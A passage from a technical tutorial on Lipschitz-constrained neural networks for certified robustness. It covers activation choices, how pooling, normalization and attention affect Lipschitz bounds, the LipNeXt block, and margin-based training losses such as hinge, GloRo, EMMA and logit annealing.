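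A more general option is to learn each activation as a linear spline, a curve made of straight pieces. *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues, 2022) proves that no other activation that acts on each unit separately lets Lipschitz-constrained networks approximate more functions than a spline with three adjustable pieces. With spectral-norm constraints, these splines are also at least as expressive as GroupSort.

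Ducotterd and colleagues developed a practical way to train spline activations. They store the spline's values on an evenly spaced grid, clip the differences between neighboring values so that no slope exceeds 1 in absolute value, and sum the clipped differences to rebuild the spline. A penalty on changes of slope favors splines with few pieces. The method needs three different learning rates.

The splines fitted one-dimensional functions better than all the fixed activations, but their Wasserstein estimates were about the same as those from GroupSort and Householder activations. With seven-layer networks on the digits, the estimate was 0.960 for ReLU, 1.436 for GroupSort, 1.440 for Householder and 1.439 for splines. Splines were best at removing noise from photographs, and ReLU was worst, at all three noise levels. With a moderate penalty, the splines in these denoising networks averaged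 only 1.07 to 1.44 pieces, so most units had become linear, but every network kept at least one unit with three or more pieces.

Leaving some units linear is also the idea behind β-Abs, the activation that Hu and colleagues introduced with LipNeXt in 2026. It takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. With β = 0.5, it is equivalent to MaxMin up to a rotation. They compared four versions in their 256-million-parameter network, with these results in percent:

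| Activation | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, CRA at 36/255 | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy | CIFAR-100, CRA at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 84.4 | 72.7 | 56.9 | 43.5 |
| β = 0.5 | 84.6 | 72.9 | 57.1 | 43.8 |
| β = 0.75 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 57.4 | 44.1 |
| β = 1 | 84.3 | 72.5 | 56.5 | 43.2 |

The best setting, β = 0.75, beats MaxMin by 0.5 to 0.6 points in every column. MaxMin and β = 0.5 can represent the same functions but still differ by 0.2 to 0.3 points, so differences in training could explain much of the advantage of β = 0.75. Hu and colleagues attribute the lower scores at β = 1 to the loss of the channels that pass their input through unchanged.

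### Which activation to use

MaxMin is a sensible default for certified image classifiers. It has nothing to tune, and *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) lists five papers from 2021 to 2023 that used it to reach state-of-the-art certified accuracy. β-Abs is simpler to compute because it does not compare units, and trying a few values of β may add a few tenths of a point.

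Householder activations are worth trying when a network has to be very deep, because they start out as MaxMin and add only one parameter per pair of channels. But they suit only the Euclidean norm. At θ = 45°, for example, the activation turns (1, 1) into (1.41, 0), which increases the maximum norm by 41%.

FullSort and GroupSort with larger groups are better suited to estimating Wasserstein distances with shallow networks, where the main limit is the range of functions the network can represent. Learned splines make sense for regression tasks such as denoising, if the improvement justifies the extra tuning. N-activations have stronger theoretical support than MaxMin, but so far they haven't shown a comparable advantage in certified accuracy.

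ReLU can still be useful inside certain layers. Prach and Lampert define a CPL layer as x − (2/‖P‖²) · Pᵀ · ReLU(Px + b), where P is a weight matrix. For a single input with P = 1 and b = 0, this is x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. Theorem 1 does not apply because the layer combines ReLU's output with the original input, and the result can decrease even though ReLU cannot. If P is orthogonal, the whole layer preserves the gradient's norm.

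## Assembling the network: residual connections, pooling, normalization and attention

Modern networks also add branches together, downsample images, normalize activations and, in transformers, mix distant parts of the input through attention. The composition rule applies to these operations too, but some common ones have a Lipschitz constant above 1 and a few have no finite Lipschitz constant. The constants below are for the Euclidean norm.

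### Residual connections

A residual block x + g(x) can have Lipschitz constant 2 even if g has constant 1. For example, if g(x) = x, the block computes 2x, and 32 such blocks in sequence multiply their input by 2³², or about 4.3 billion. Parseval networks average the two branches to avoid this growth.

One remedy is to give the branch a small weight. *LipsFormer* (2023) describes an image transformer with blocks of the form x + αg(x). With M blocks and α = 1/M, the product bound is (1 + κ/M)^M, where κ is the largest Lipschitz constant of any branch. This never exceeds e^κ, which is about 2.72 for κ = 1 but about 22,000 for κ = 10. Newhouse and colleagues use the weighted average (1 − 1/M)·x + (1/M)·g(x), as in Parseval networks but with fixed weights.

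Averaging branches reduces the slope wherever their slopes differ. For example, the equal average of x and |x| is ReLU(x), which is flat for negative inputs because the branches' slopes there, 1 and −1, cancel.

LiResNet, a 2023 network for certified classification, keeps the plain sum but makes the branch linear, so the block computes x + Wx and applies the activation afterwards. The sum is then a single linear map, I + W, whose norm can be much smaller than 1 + ‖W‖. The norm is 1.41 instead of 2 if W is a quarter turn, and 0.5 instead of 1.5 if W is −0.5 times the identity. Hu and colleagues report estimating each block's constant by power iteration and penalizing the product of these constants during training.

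The CPL layer from the last two sections keeps both the shortcut and a nonlinear branch:

x − τ · Wᵀ · ReLU(Wx + b), with τ = 2/‖W‖²

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) gives the general condition that the constant is at most 1 for every τ from 0 to 2/‖W‖². To see why, consider two inputs that differ by d. Their difference is u = Wd before ReLU and s after it.

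1. ReLU never reverses a difference or enlarges it, so each entry of s lies between 0 and the matching entry of u. The inner product ⟨u, s⟩ is therefore at least ‖s‖².
2. The two outputs differ by d − τWᵀs, whose squared length is ‖d‖² − 2τ⟨u, s⟩ + τ²‖Wᵀs‖².
3. By step 1, and because ‖Wᵀs‖ is at most ‖W‖·‖s‖, this is at most ‖d‖² − τ(2 − τ‖W‖²)‖s‖².
4. The subtracted term is never negative while τ is at most 2/‖W‖², so the outputs are no further apart than the inputs.

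The proof fails for activations that can decrease. If W = 1, b = 0 and the activation is the absolute value instead of ReLU, the layer becomes x − 2|x|, which has slope 3 for negative x. The layer is also sensitive to errors in ‖W‖. If power iteration returns 0.95 for a norm of 1, the slope for positive x is 1 − 2/0.95², or about −1.22.

### Pooling, padding and concatenation

Average pooling replaces each k × k patch with its mean. This is a linear map with k² weights of 1/k² per patch, so its Lipschitz constant is 1/k when patches don't overlap. Averaging a final 8 × 8 feature map therefore divides every margin by up to 8 for no benefit. Multiplying the result by k makes the constant 1.

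Max pooling has Lipschitz constant 1 if its windows don't overlap. If they overlap, one pixel can be the largest value in several windows, and the constant is √m, where m is the largest number of windows that share a pixel. AlexNet uses 3 × 3 windows two pixels apart, so m is 4 and the constant is 2. The AlexNet bound of 793,000 in the first section is based on a pooling constant of 1. AlexNet has three of these pooling layers, so the correct bound is eight times as large, about 6.3 million.

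L2 pooling, which LipNeXt uses before its last layer, takes the square root of the sum of squares in each channel. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, because the lengths of two vectors never differ by more than the distance between them. Its output is never smaller than that of max pooling or rescaled average pooling. For a channel with 64 positions that all equal 1, L2 pooling and rescaled average pooling both give 8, while max pooling gives 1. If one position is 1 and the rest are 0, L2 and max pooling give 1 and rescaled average pooling gives 0.125. L2 pooling loses the sign, so a channel and its negative give the same output.

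Adding a bias shifts every output by the same amount, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Reshaping and reordering preserve lengths, so they also have constant 1. Strides, cropping and zero padding have constant at most 1 (see the section on spectral normalization), but padding that repeats pixels has a larger constant. If a border one pixel wide copies the edge of the image, each corner pixel appears four times, so the constant is √4 = 2.

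If two branches with Lipschitz constants a and b receive the same input, concatenating their outputs gives a constant of √(a² + b²). For example, two copies of the identity turn x into (x, x), which is √2 times as long. If the branches receive separate groups of channels, the constant is only the larger of a and b.

If the certificate uses the distances between the rows of the last layer's weight matrix, as described earlier, the product bound only has to cover the layers before it.

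### Normalization

Batch normalization subtracts a mean from each channel, divides by a standard deviation and multiplies by a learned factor γ. During training, the mean and deviation come from the current batch, so each image's output depends on the other images in the batch. At prediction time, the mean and deviation are fixed, so the layer is linear apart from an added constant. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest value of |γ|/√(v + ε) over the channels, where v is the stored variance and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A channel with γ = 1 and v = 0.01 gives a constant of about 10. One can merge the layer into the preceding convolution and bound the result as one map.

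Many programs also standardize the pixels before the first layer. Dividing by a standard deviation of 0.25, which is typical for CIFAR-10, multiplies distances by 4. A certificate that ignores this step gives radii four times too large in pixel units.

Layer normalization, the usual choice in transformers, computes the mean and variance from the current input. When the entries are nearly equal, the variance is close to zero and the layer divides by little more than √ε. With γ = 1, its Lipschitz constant is 1/√ε, which is 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶. If ε is 0, the constant is infinite. Group normalization has the same problem because it does the same computation within groups of channels.

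CenterNorm, introduced with *LipsFormer*, subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean is a projection with norm 1, so CenterNorm's Lipschitz constant is the largest |γ|. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) replaced group normalization with CenterNorm because the tiny ε in group normalization made training under a Lipschitz constraint unstable.

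### Why dot-product attention has no global constant

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or image patches, and represents each as a vector. Attention multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. For each token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key, and softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for that token is the weighted average of all the tokens' values.

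Dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant because it multiplies the attention weights by the values, and both depend on the input. The softmax does not cause this, since its Lipschitz constant is only 1/2. Even the simple product x · x has no Lipschitz constant on the whole real line. Gated layers, which multiply two branches together, have the same problem.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention has no global constant in any ℓp norm. Their argument is easiest to see with tokens that are single numbers and weights equal to 1. When one token is 0, all its scores are 0 and its output is the plain average of the N tokens. The slope of that output with respect to the token is then

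(variance of all tokens) + 1/N

The variance has no upper bound. For the tokens 0, 100 and −100, the slope is 6,667. Moving the first token from 0 to 0.05 shifts almost all of its weight to the token at 100 and raises its output from 0 to 99.3.

Pixel values are bounded, so an image transformer does have a finite Lipschitz constant, but it depends on the maximum length of the token vectors. *Stability of Measure-to-Measure Transformers on Sub-Gaussian Data* (2026) gives the bound ‖A‖ · ‖V‖ · ‖W‖ · R² for changes to the query token alone, where R is that maximum length, A combines the query and key weights, and V and W are the value and output weights. In the example this is 10,000. For changes to the other tokens, the bound contains the factor e^(4‖A‖R²), which exceeds 10¹⁵ when ‖A‖ is 1 and R is 3. The constant can also grow with the number of tokens n, but Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023),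 in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, show that it is at most proportional to √n when the tokens lie in a bounded region.

### Attention with a known bound

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key. This L2 attention has a global Lipschitz constant if the query and key matrices are the same, but not for arbitrary matrices. Their bound in the Euclidean norm grows roughly as √N · log N, where N is the number of tokens. For 196 image patches and 12 attention heads of 64 dimensions each, with every weight matrix of norm 1, the bound is about 82 for a single layer. Multiplying the bounds of twelve such layers gives about 10²³.

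*LipsFormer* instead compares queries and keys by the cosine of the angle between them, so vectors with large norms cannot produce large scores. Computing the cosine requires dividing by those norms, which again needs a positive ε. Newhouse and colleagues point out that the official code appears to set ε to 0 for queries and keys, which may rule out any Lipschitz bound.

Newhouse and colleagues kept dot-product attention in their language models but divided the dot products by the dimension d instead of the usual √d. If the entries of two vectors have a root-mean-square size of at most 1, their dot product is at most d in absolute value, so the scores stay between −1 and 1. Attention then has Lipschitz constant 1 when a change is measured by its largest root-mean-square size over the tokens. They also removed layer normalization, averaged the residual branches and divided the GELU activation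 by its steepest slope, 1.1289. To bound the network's Lipschitz constant, they first computed how large the activations can get at each layer, then used those limits to bound the constant of each attention layer.

This works well for very small models. One with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 predicted 60% of the characters in Shakespeare's text correctly. The 145-million-parameter models from the first section differ in the limit on each weight matrix's rescaled norm. A limit of 1 gave a bound of 10, and a limit of 8 gave 36.5% accuracy and a bound of 10¹¹⁰. The model with a limit of 16 matched the ordinary model, but its bound was 10²⁶⁴. Such large bounds are useless for certification, although they are probably far above the true constants. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation was 160 in the model with a limit of 16 and 148,480 in the ordinary model.

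Furuya and colleagues apply the idea behind the residual step to attention. With a query x and other tokens y, their layer computes

x − η · (weighted average of Ay), with weights proportional to e^⟨x, Ay⟩

The Jacobian with respect to x is I − ηC, where C is the weighted covariance of the vectors Ay. The same kind of variance made the slope unbounded in Kim and colleagues' proof, but this layer subtracts it. The eigenvalues of C lie between 0 and the largest ‖Ay‖², so the Lipschitz constant is at most 1 if η ≤ 2 / max ‖Ay‖².

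The Lipschitz bound of 1 holds only when the query changes and the other tokens stay fixed. An attacker can change every patch of an image, and the constant for changes to the other tokens is finite but can exceed 1. Furuya and colleagues acknowledge that the safe step size depends on the range of each layer's inputs and may be hard to certify. They also cite an anonymous ICLR 2026 submission, *Globally 1-Lipschitz Attention Without Sequence-Length Dependence*, which builds a 1-Lipschitz self-attention layer from related ideas.

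Certified results for image transformers are still modest. Menon and colleagues list CertViT, which uses L2 attention, with a CRA at 36/255 of 33.1% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on Tiny ImageNet. Their own network reaches 65.2% and 28.1%, but it replaces attention with shifts of the image. LiResNet, with the same number of parameters, reaches 70.0% and 33.6%. Menon and colleagues also multiply their network's constant by 1 − p at prediction time, where p is the dropout rate, the share of units that training switches off at random. This is correct only if the network multiplies its activations by the same factor at prediction time. Most current software rescales activations during training instead, in which case the reduced constant would make the certified radii too large.

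Another approach keeps standard attention unchanged and bounds its sensitivity near each input. *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention*, by Havens, Araujo and colleagues, obtains nontrivial certificates for vision transformers this way. But Brau and colleagues write in their 2026 tutorial that they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Attention is therefore currently a poor choice for a network whose predictions must be certified.

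### The LipNeXt block

LipNeXt keeps LiResNet's overall layout but replaces its blocks with new ones that mix neighboring pixels by shifting channels. Its input is a grid of pixels with C channels each, and every block applies the same steps:

1. Add a positional embedding, one learned number per pixel, to all the channels of that pixel.
2. Multiply each pixel's channels by an orthogonal matrix R, which the optimizer keeps orthogonal.
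3. Shift a sixteenth of the channels one pixel to the left, and equal shares to the right, up and down. The remaining three quarters stay in place. Values that leave the grid reappear on the opposite side.
4. Multiply by Rᵀ, which undoes the rotation.
5. Multiply by another orthogonal matrix M and add a bias.
6. Apply β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

Every step has Lipschitz constant 1 and preserves the gradient's norm, so the whole block does too. After the last block, L2 pooling reduces each channel to one number for the final linear layer.

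Without the shift, Rᵀ would cancel R. For example, suppose one pixel has the channel values (1, 0), its neighbors are zero, and R has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The rotation turns (1, 0) into (0.6, −0.8). Shifting the first channel to the right moves 0.6 to the neighbor and leaves −0.8 at the original pixel. Rotating back gives (0.64, −0.48) at the original pixel and (0.36, 0.48) at its neighbor. The value has spread over two pixels and two channels, as it would in a convolution, and its total length is still 1. If M is the identity and the bias is zero, β-Abs on the first channel changes nothing here, and L2 pooling gives (0.734, 0.679), which also has length 1.

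Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem about single-channel convolutions with circular padding and no stride. Such a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift, possibly with the sign reversed.

The theorem also needs a condition on image size. On a ring of three pixels, the kernel (2, 2, −1)/3 preserves every length but is not a shift. The printed proof misses this case because it treats an inequality as an equality. The theorem holds for a k × k kernel if the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high, which means 5 pixels for a 3 × 3 kernel. The convolution maps an image with a single bright pixel to a copy of the kernel. A map that preserves lengths also preserves right angles, so copies of the kernel at different positions must be at right angles to each other. In one dimension, if the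 kernel had two or more nonzero entries, one copy could be shifted until its first nonzero entry met the last nonzero entry of the other. Only that pair of nonzero entries would overlap, and its product isn't zero, so the copies would not be at right angles. The kernel must therefore have a single nonzero entry. The same argument works in two dimensions if the entries are ordered row by row.

The theorem covers only convolutions that treat each channel separately. With several channels, orthogonal convolutions can be much more varied. As the example shows, the rotations before and after the shift produce some of them.

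The shift and the positional embedding both improve CRA. On CIFAR-10, CRA at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6% without shifts and to 67.4% when every channel shifted. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every channel removes information about absolute position. Circular padding gave higher CRA than zero padding with the embedding (73.2% versus 72.6%) but slightly lower CRA without it (72.1% versus 72.4%), presumably because the zeros mark the edges. Zero padding would also keep the Lipschitz constant at 1, but it loses some slope by discarding values at the edge.

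The printed code for the β-Abs function needs correcting before reuse because it computes the number of channels to change from the height of the image instead of the total number of channels. For a 16 × 16 grid with 2,048 channels, it would take the absolute value of 12 channels instead of 1,536. The function would still have Lipschitz constant 1, but it would be almost linear.

### Auditing a network

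The product of the Lipschitz constants of the parts that any network runs in sequence at prediction time is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. In the table, a and b are the constants of two branches.

| Part | Euclidean constant | Safe use |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel standardization | 1 / smallest standard deviation | count it, or leave it out |
| Linear layer or convolution | spectral norm of the whole map | normalize it or make it orthogonal |
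| Bias, positional embedding, reshaping, circular shift | 1 | no change needed |
| ReLU, absolute value, MaxMin | 1 | prefer the last two |
| GELU | 1.13 | divide by 1.13 |
| Sum of two branches | at most a + b | use a weighted average |
| Linear residual x + Wx | norm of I + W | bound it as one map |
| x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b) | at most 1 if 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖² | use an upper bound on ‖W‖ |
| Concatenation, same input | at most √(a² + b²) | divide by this number |
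| Concatenation, separate channels | larger of a and b | no change needed |
| Product of two branches | none in general | avoid it |
| Max pooling | √m, for m windows sharing a pixel | use windows that don't overlap |
| Average pooling, k × k, no overlap | 1/k | multiply by k |
| L2 pooling, no overlap | 1 | no change needed |
| Stride, cropping, zero padding | at most 1 | no change needed |
| Padding that copies the edge, one pixel wide | 2 | pad with zeros or wrap around |
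| Batch normalization | largest \|γ\|/√(v + ε) | merge it into the convolution |
| Layer normalization | up to largest \|γ\|/√ε | subtract the mean only |
| Dropout | 1 if inactive at prediction time | take no discount |
| Dot-product attention | none for unbounded inputs | replace it with shifts or convolutions |
| L2 attention, shared query and key weights | bound grows as √N · log N | keep the number of tokens small |
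| Last linear layer | distance between two classes' rows | use the pairwise certificate |

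## Training for large margins

A network built from the parts in the last section gives valid certificates even before training, but the certified radii may be close to zero. Brau and colleagues point out that the radii can stay that small if the training loss ignores the margin. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, works best when a network can make its scores arbitrarily large, which a 1-Lipschitz network cannot do.

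### Why ordinary cross-entropy works badly

Cross-entropy turns the scores into probabilities with softmax and takes the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. With two classes and a single score f, it is

log(1 + e^(−τ·y·f(x)))

where y is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and τ is a scale factor that standard software sets to 1. The product y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is correct, and for a 1-Lipschitz network it is then a certified radius.

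The loss approaches zero only as y·f(x) grows without limit. In an ordinary network, training can keep increasing y·f(x) by scaling up the weights. When Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) trained such a network on handwritten digits in *Pay attention to your loss*, the spectral norm of its weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs, while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

A 1-Lipschitz network cannot do this. If a cat image and a dog image are 3.24 apart, their scores differ by at most 3.24. The lowest total loss for the pair comes from scores of 1.62 and −1.62, which leave a loss of 0.18 on each image. Well-classified images therefore keep influencing training, and τ determines how much. The table gives the absolute slope of the loss with respect to the score, divided by τ, for three images.

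| y·f(x) | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (safely correct) | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 (barely correct) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| −0.5 (wrong) | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.99 |

With τ = 0.1, all three images have almost equal weight in the loss, but with τ = 10 the first has almost none.

A small example shows how this can reduce accuracy. Half the dogs are at 0 on a line and half are at 2. There are equally many cats, 40% of them at 1 and 60% at 3. A function that zigzags between −0.5 and 0.5 has slope 1 or −1 and classifies every animal correctly. With τ = 0.1, however, the loss is lowest for roughly f(x) = x − 1.6, which misclassifies 45% of the animals. With τ = 1, the function with the lowest loss classifies them all correctly. Only the product of τ and the distances matters, so the default τ = 1 would also lead to the 45% error if neighboring points were 0.1 apart.

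### The two limits of the temperature

Béthune and colleagues multiply the scores by τ and call it the temperature. Most other papers on these losses divide the scores by a temperature t, so t = 1/τ and a high temperature in those papers corresponds to a low τ. The rest of this section uses t for the divisor.

When τ is close to zero, the loss is approximately log 2 − τ·y·f(x)/2. Minimizing it therefore maximizes the average of y·f(x), which is the mean certified radius, counting the radius as negative for misclassified points. When the classes are equally common, this is the same problem as estimating the Wasserstein distance between them, so the solution is called the Wasserstein classifier.

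That classifier has the best average certificate but can be very inaccurate. In the example on the line, x − c has a higher average y·f(x) than the zigzag (0.6 for any cutoff c, compared with 0.5), but even the best cutoff misclassifies 20% of the animals. Béthune and colleagues prove that the error can come arbitrarily close to 50%, even when the two classes never overlap.

As τ grows, the solution approaches the highest possible accuracy on the training data. Raising τ has the same effect as allowing a larger Lipschitz constant, so it also brings back overfitting. When Béthune and colleagues trained on fractions of CIFAR-10, networks with a larger τ needed more images to close the gap between training and validation accuracy. In another experiment, each class consisted of a large cluster with 90% of the data and a small one with 10%. The network treated the small clusters as noise when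 τ was low and fit them when τ was high.

They conclude that the default τ = 1 partly causes the poor accuracy reported for 1-Lipschitz networks. After they tuned the loss, a small convolutional network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 without residual connections, batch normalization or dropout. That setting favored accuracy over certified radius. A later section discusses whether the constraint itself limits accuracy.

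### Hinge losses

In the formulas below, M is the true class's score minus its strongest rival's, and ε is the radius that training aims for. By the certificate formula, the network needs M to exceed √2·L·ε. The multiclass hinge loss measures the shortfall directly:

max(0, m − M), with m = √2·L·ε

Its only parameter is the target margin m. It pushes equally hard on every image below the target and ignores every image above it.

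The hinge-Kantorovich-Rubinstein (HKR) loss also keeps a reward for wider margins beyond the target. For two classes and a single score, it is

−y·f(x) + α · max(0, m − y·f(x))

The first term alone gives the Wasserstein classifier. The second is a hinge, and its weight α controls the balance between average radius and accuracy. The gradient of the loss with respect to the network's output has size 1 + α for images below the target and 1 for all others. In the example on the line, with m = 0.5, the zigzag is the best function for every α above 0.25.

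### Cross-entropy with an offset and a temperature

Tsuzuku and colleagues' Lipschitz-margin training adds √2·L·ε to the score of every class except the true one before applying cross-entropy. This trains the network to score the true class above the others by more than √2·L·ε. If L is the computed bound of an unconstrained network, lowering L also reduces the loss.

Subtracting the same amount from the true class's score has an identical effect, because softmax depends only on differences. Prach and Lampert use this form and add a temperature:

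t · CE((f(x) − m·e_y)/t, y)

Here CE is ordinary cross-entropy on scores, and e_y is a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The offset m sets the target margin, and Brau and colleagues give √2·L·ε as a typical value. The temperature t sets how sharply the loss distinguishes images below that margin from those above it. As t approaches zero, the formula becomes the hinge loss. As t grows, the loss gives every image nearly equal weight, as in the Wasserstein limit. Consistent with this, Brau and colleagues report that a larger t raises CRA at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

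### GloRo and EMMA

Leino and colleagues' GloRo networks have the extra "abstain" output described earlier. For a correctly classified image, it equals

f_⊥(x) = largest value, over all rivals j, of f_j(x) + ε·K_j

where K_j is the Lipschitz constant of the score difference between the true class and class j. Training applies cross-entropy to all the outputs, including this one, with the true class as the label. The loss therefore rewards predictions that are both correct and certified at radius ε. GloRo leaves the weights unconstrained and computes K_j from the layers' norms in every forward pass, so the gradient also lowers those norms. A later section examines whether this makes the bound tighter.

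The extra output depends only on the rival that comes closest to winning. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023), which introduced LiResNet, describes this as a problem when there are many classes. In the first 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the closest rival changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of the images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. When the closest rival changes, training can undo the progress made against the previous one.

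Their alternative, EMMA (efficient margin maximization), handicaps the true class against all rivals at once:

−log( e^(f_y) / (e^(f_y) + Σ e^(f_j + ε_j·K_j)) ), summed over all rivals j

The radius ε_j differs for each rival and each image. It is the radius already certified against that rival, (f_y − f_j)/K_j, clipped to the range from 0 to ε. If a rival scores higher than the true class, ε_j is 0 and the loss treats that rival as ordinary cross-entropy would. As the certified radius grows, so does the handicap, until ε_j reaches the target ε.

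When ε_j lies between 0 and ε, the handicap raises the rival's score to exactly the true class's score. Backpropagation has to treat ε_j as a constant, because otherwise the two scores would move together and the rival would contribute nothing to the gradient.

Hu and colleagues also tried a fixed handicap that used the full ε from the start. To avoid underfitting, they had to use weaker data augmentation or a smaller ε. The gap between clean accuracy and CRA was then notably larger, and overall performance was worse than with EMMA.

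### Logit annealing

Singla and colleagues used certificate regularization, which subtracts γ·max(M, 0) from cross-entropy. This rewards wider margins on all correctly classified images, without an upper limit. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the regularizer because its gradient jumps suddenly at M = 0 and it tends to dominate training. The paper argues that a 1-Lipschitz network cannot give every image a wide margin, and that training should stop using capacity on images that already have one.

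Their logit annealing loss is

−T · (1 − p)^β · log p

where p is the true class's probability after subtracting an offset ξ from its score and dividing all scores by a temperature T. The factor (1 − p)^β shrinks toward zero as p rises, so the loss fades out for images with large margins. The default settings are T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. An offset of 2 corresponds to a radius of 1.41, more than three times 108/255, so without the extra factor the loss would keep pushing long after the network had certified the image.

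Lai and colleagues support the idea of limited capacity with a theorem, but its bound is too weak to prove the point. The theorem's lower bound on the average margin loss contains a term that they bound by 2L/s times the average length of the images, where s is the margin at which the loss reaches zero. A CIFAR image with every color value at 0.5 has length 27.7, so with that as the average length and L = 1, the guaranteed lower bound is negative unless s exceeds about 55, far more than the margins in question.

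Margins are limited all the same, because certified balls around images with different predictions cannot overlap, as noted earlier for digits.

### One image through the losses

The scores from earlier were 2.1, 1.7 and 0.3. If the first class is correct and the network has Lipschitz constant 1, a target radius of 108/255 requires a margin of 0.599, but these scores give a margin of only 0.4. The "push" below is how fast the loss falls as the true class's score rises.

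- **Ordinary cross-entropy.** Softmax gives the true class a probability of 0.545. The push is 1 − 0.545 = 0.455.
- **Hinge.** The loss is 0.599 − 0.4 = 0.199, and the push is 1.
- **Offset 0.599 and temperature 0.25.** The true class's score falls to 1.501. Dividing by 0.25 gives 6.0, 6.8 and 1.2, so its probability is 0.31 and the push is 0.69.

The next table repeats the calculation for more losses and for two images that the network already certifies at the target radius. The two images have higher top scores but the same rival scores. GloRo and EMMA use √2 as the constant for each pair of classes, and logit annealing uses its default settings.

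| Loss | Margin 0.4 | Margin 0.8 | Margin 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Hinge | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Offset 0.599, temperature 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.004 |
| GloRo | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| EMMA | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Logit annealing | 1.23 | 1.01 | 0.10 |

Multiplying a loss by a constant scales its whole row, so the comparison within each row matters most. Lipschitz-margin training, GloRo and EMMA push the safest image about 40% as hard as the uncertified one, a higher ratio than under ordinary cross-entropy. An offset alone therefore makes the loss more demanding but not more selective. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 reduces the ratio to below 1%, and logit annealing reduces it to 8%.

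The losses also differ in how they distribute their push among the rival classes. At a margin of 0.4, GloRo puts 8% of it on the third class, EMMA puts 23%, and the hinge loss puts none.

### What changing only the loss achieves

Hu and colleagues compared EMMA with GloRo's TRADES loss, a variant that balances clean accuracy against robustness. They kept the networks the same and measured CRA at 36/255. All figures are percentages.

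| Network and data | Clean, TRADES | Clean, EMMA | CRA, TRADES | CRA, EMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 58.8 | 59.2 |
| LiResNet, CIFAR-10 | 79.6 | 80.4 | 66.2 | 66.3 |
| Plain convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 53.4 | 50.6 | 34.0 | 35.0 |
| LiResNet, CIFAR-100 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 37.3 | 37.8 |
| Plain convolutional, Tiny ImageNet | 42.2 | 40.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| LiResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 45.8 | 43.6 | 28.8 | 30.0 |

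Elsewhere, the paper gives the last figure as 30.3. EMMA raises CRA in every row, and the gains tend to be larger with more classes, as its design suggests. But on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet it also lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 to 3.6 points, more than it adds to CRA. Part of its advantage may therefore come from a different balance between clean accuracy and CRA.

Lai and colleagues tested logit annealing on LiResNet and on BRONet, their own network of orthogonal convolutions. The table shows the change, in percentage points, from adding logit annealing.

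| Network and data | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet-M, CIFAR-10 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| BRONet-L, CIFAR-10 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| BRONet-M, CIFAR-100 | +0.8 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| BRONet-L, CIFAR-100 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| BRONet, ImageNet | +0.5 | +1.2 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| LiResNet, ImageNet | +0.5 | +1.3 | +1.6 | +1.8 |

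Clean accuracy improves throughout, and the CRA gains are largest on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, logit annealing moves margin from the safest images to the others, which lowers CRA at the largest radius. This loss did not appear when Lai and colleagues trained LiResNet on CIFAR-10 with additional generated images. In that setting, logit annealing raised CRA at 108/255 by 1.1 points.

They also compared certified radii on CIFAR-100. The median was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularization and 0.284 with logit annealing, and the variance was 0.073, 0.100 and 0.080, respectively. Certificate regularization spread the radii most widely, which fits the criticism that it keeps rewarding images that are already safe.

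### Choosing the training radius

The target radius affects a network far more than the choice among these recent losses. For LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues trained two versions of a two-billion-parameter network on ImageNet. Clean accuracy was 57.0% for the version meant for radius 36/255 and 41.0% for the one meant for radius 1. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy fell from 87.0% to 74.3%, 70.0% and 68.1% as the certified radius rose from 0.25 to 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

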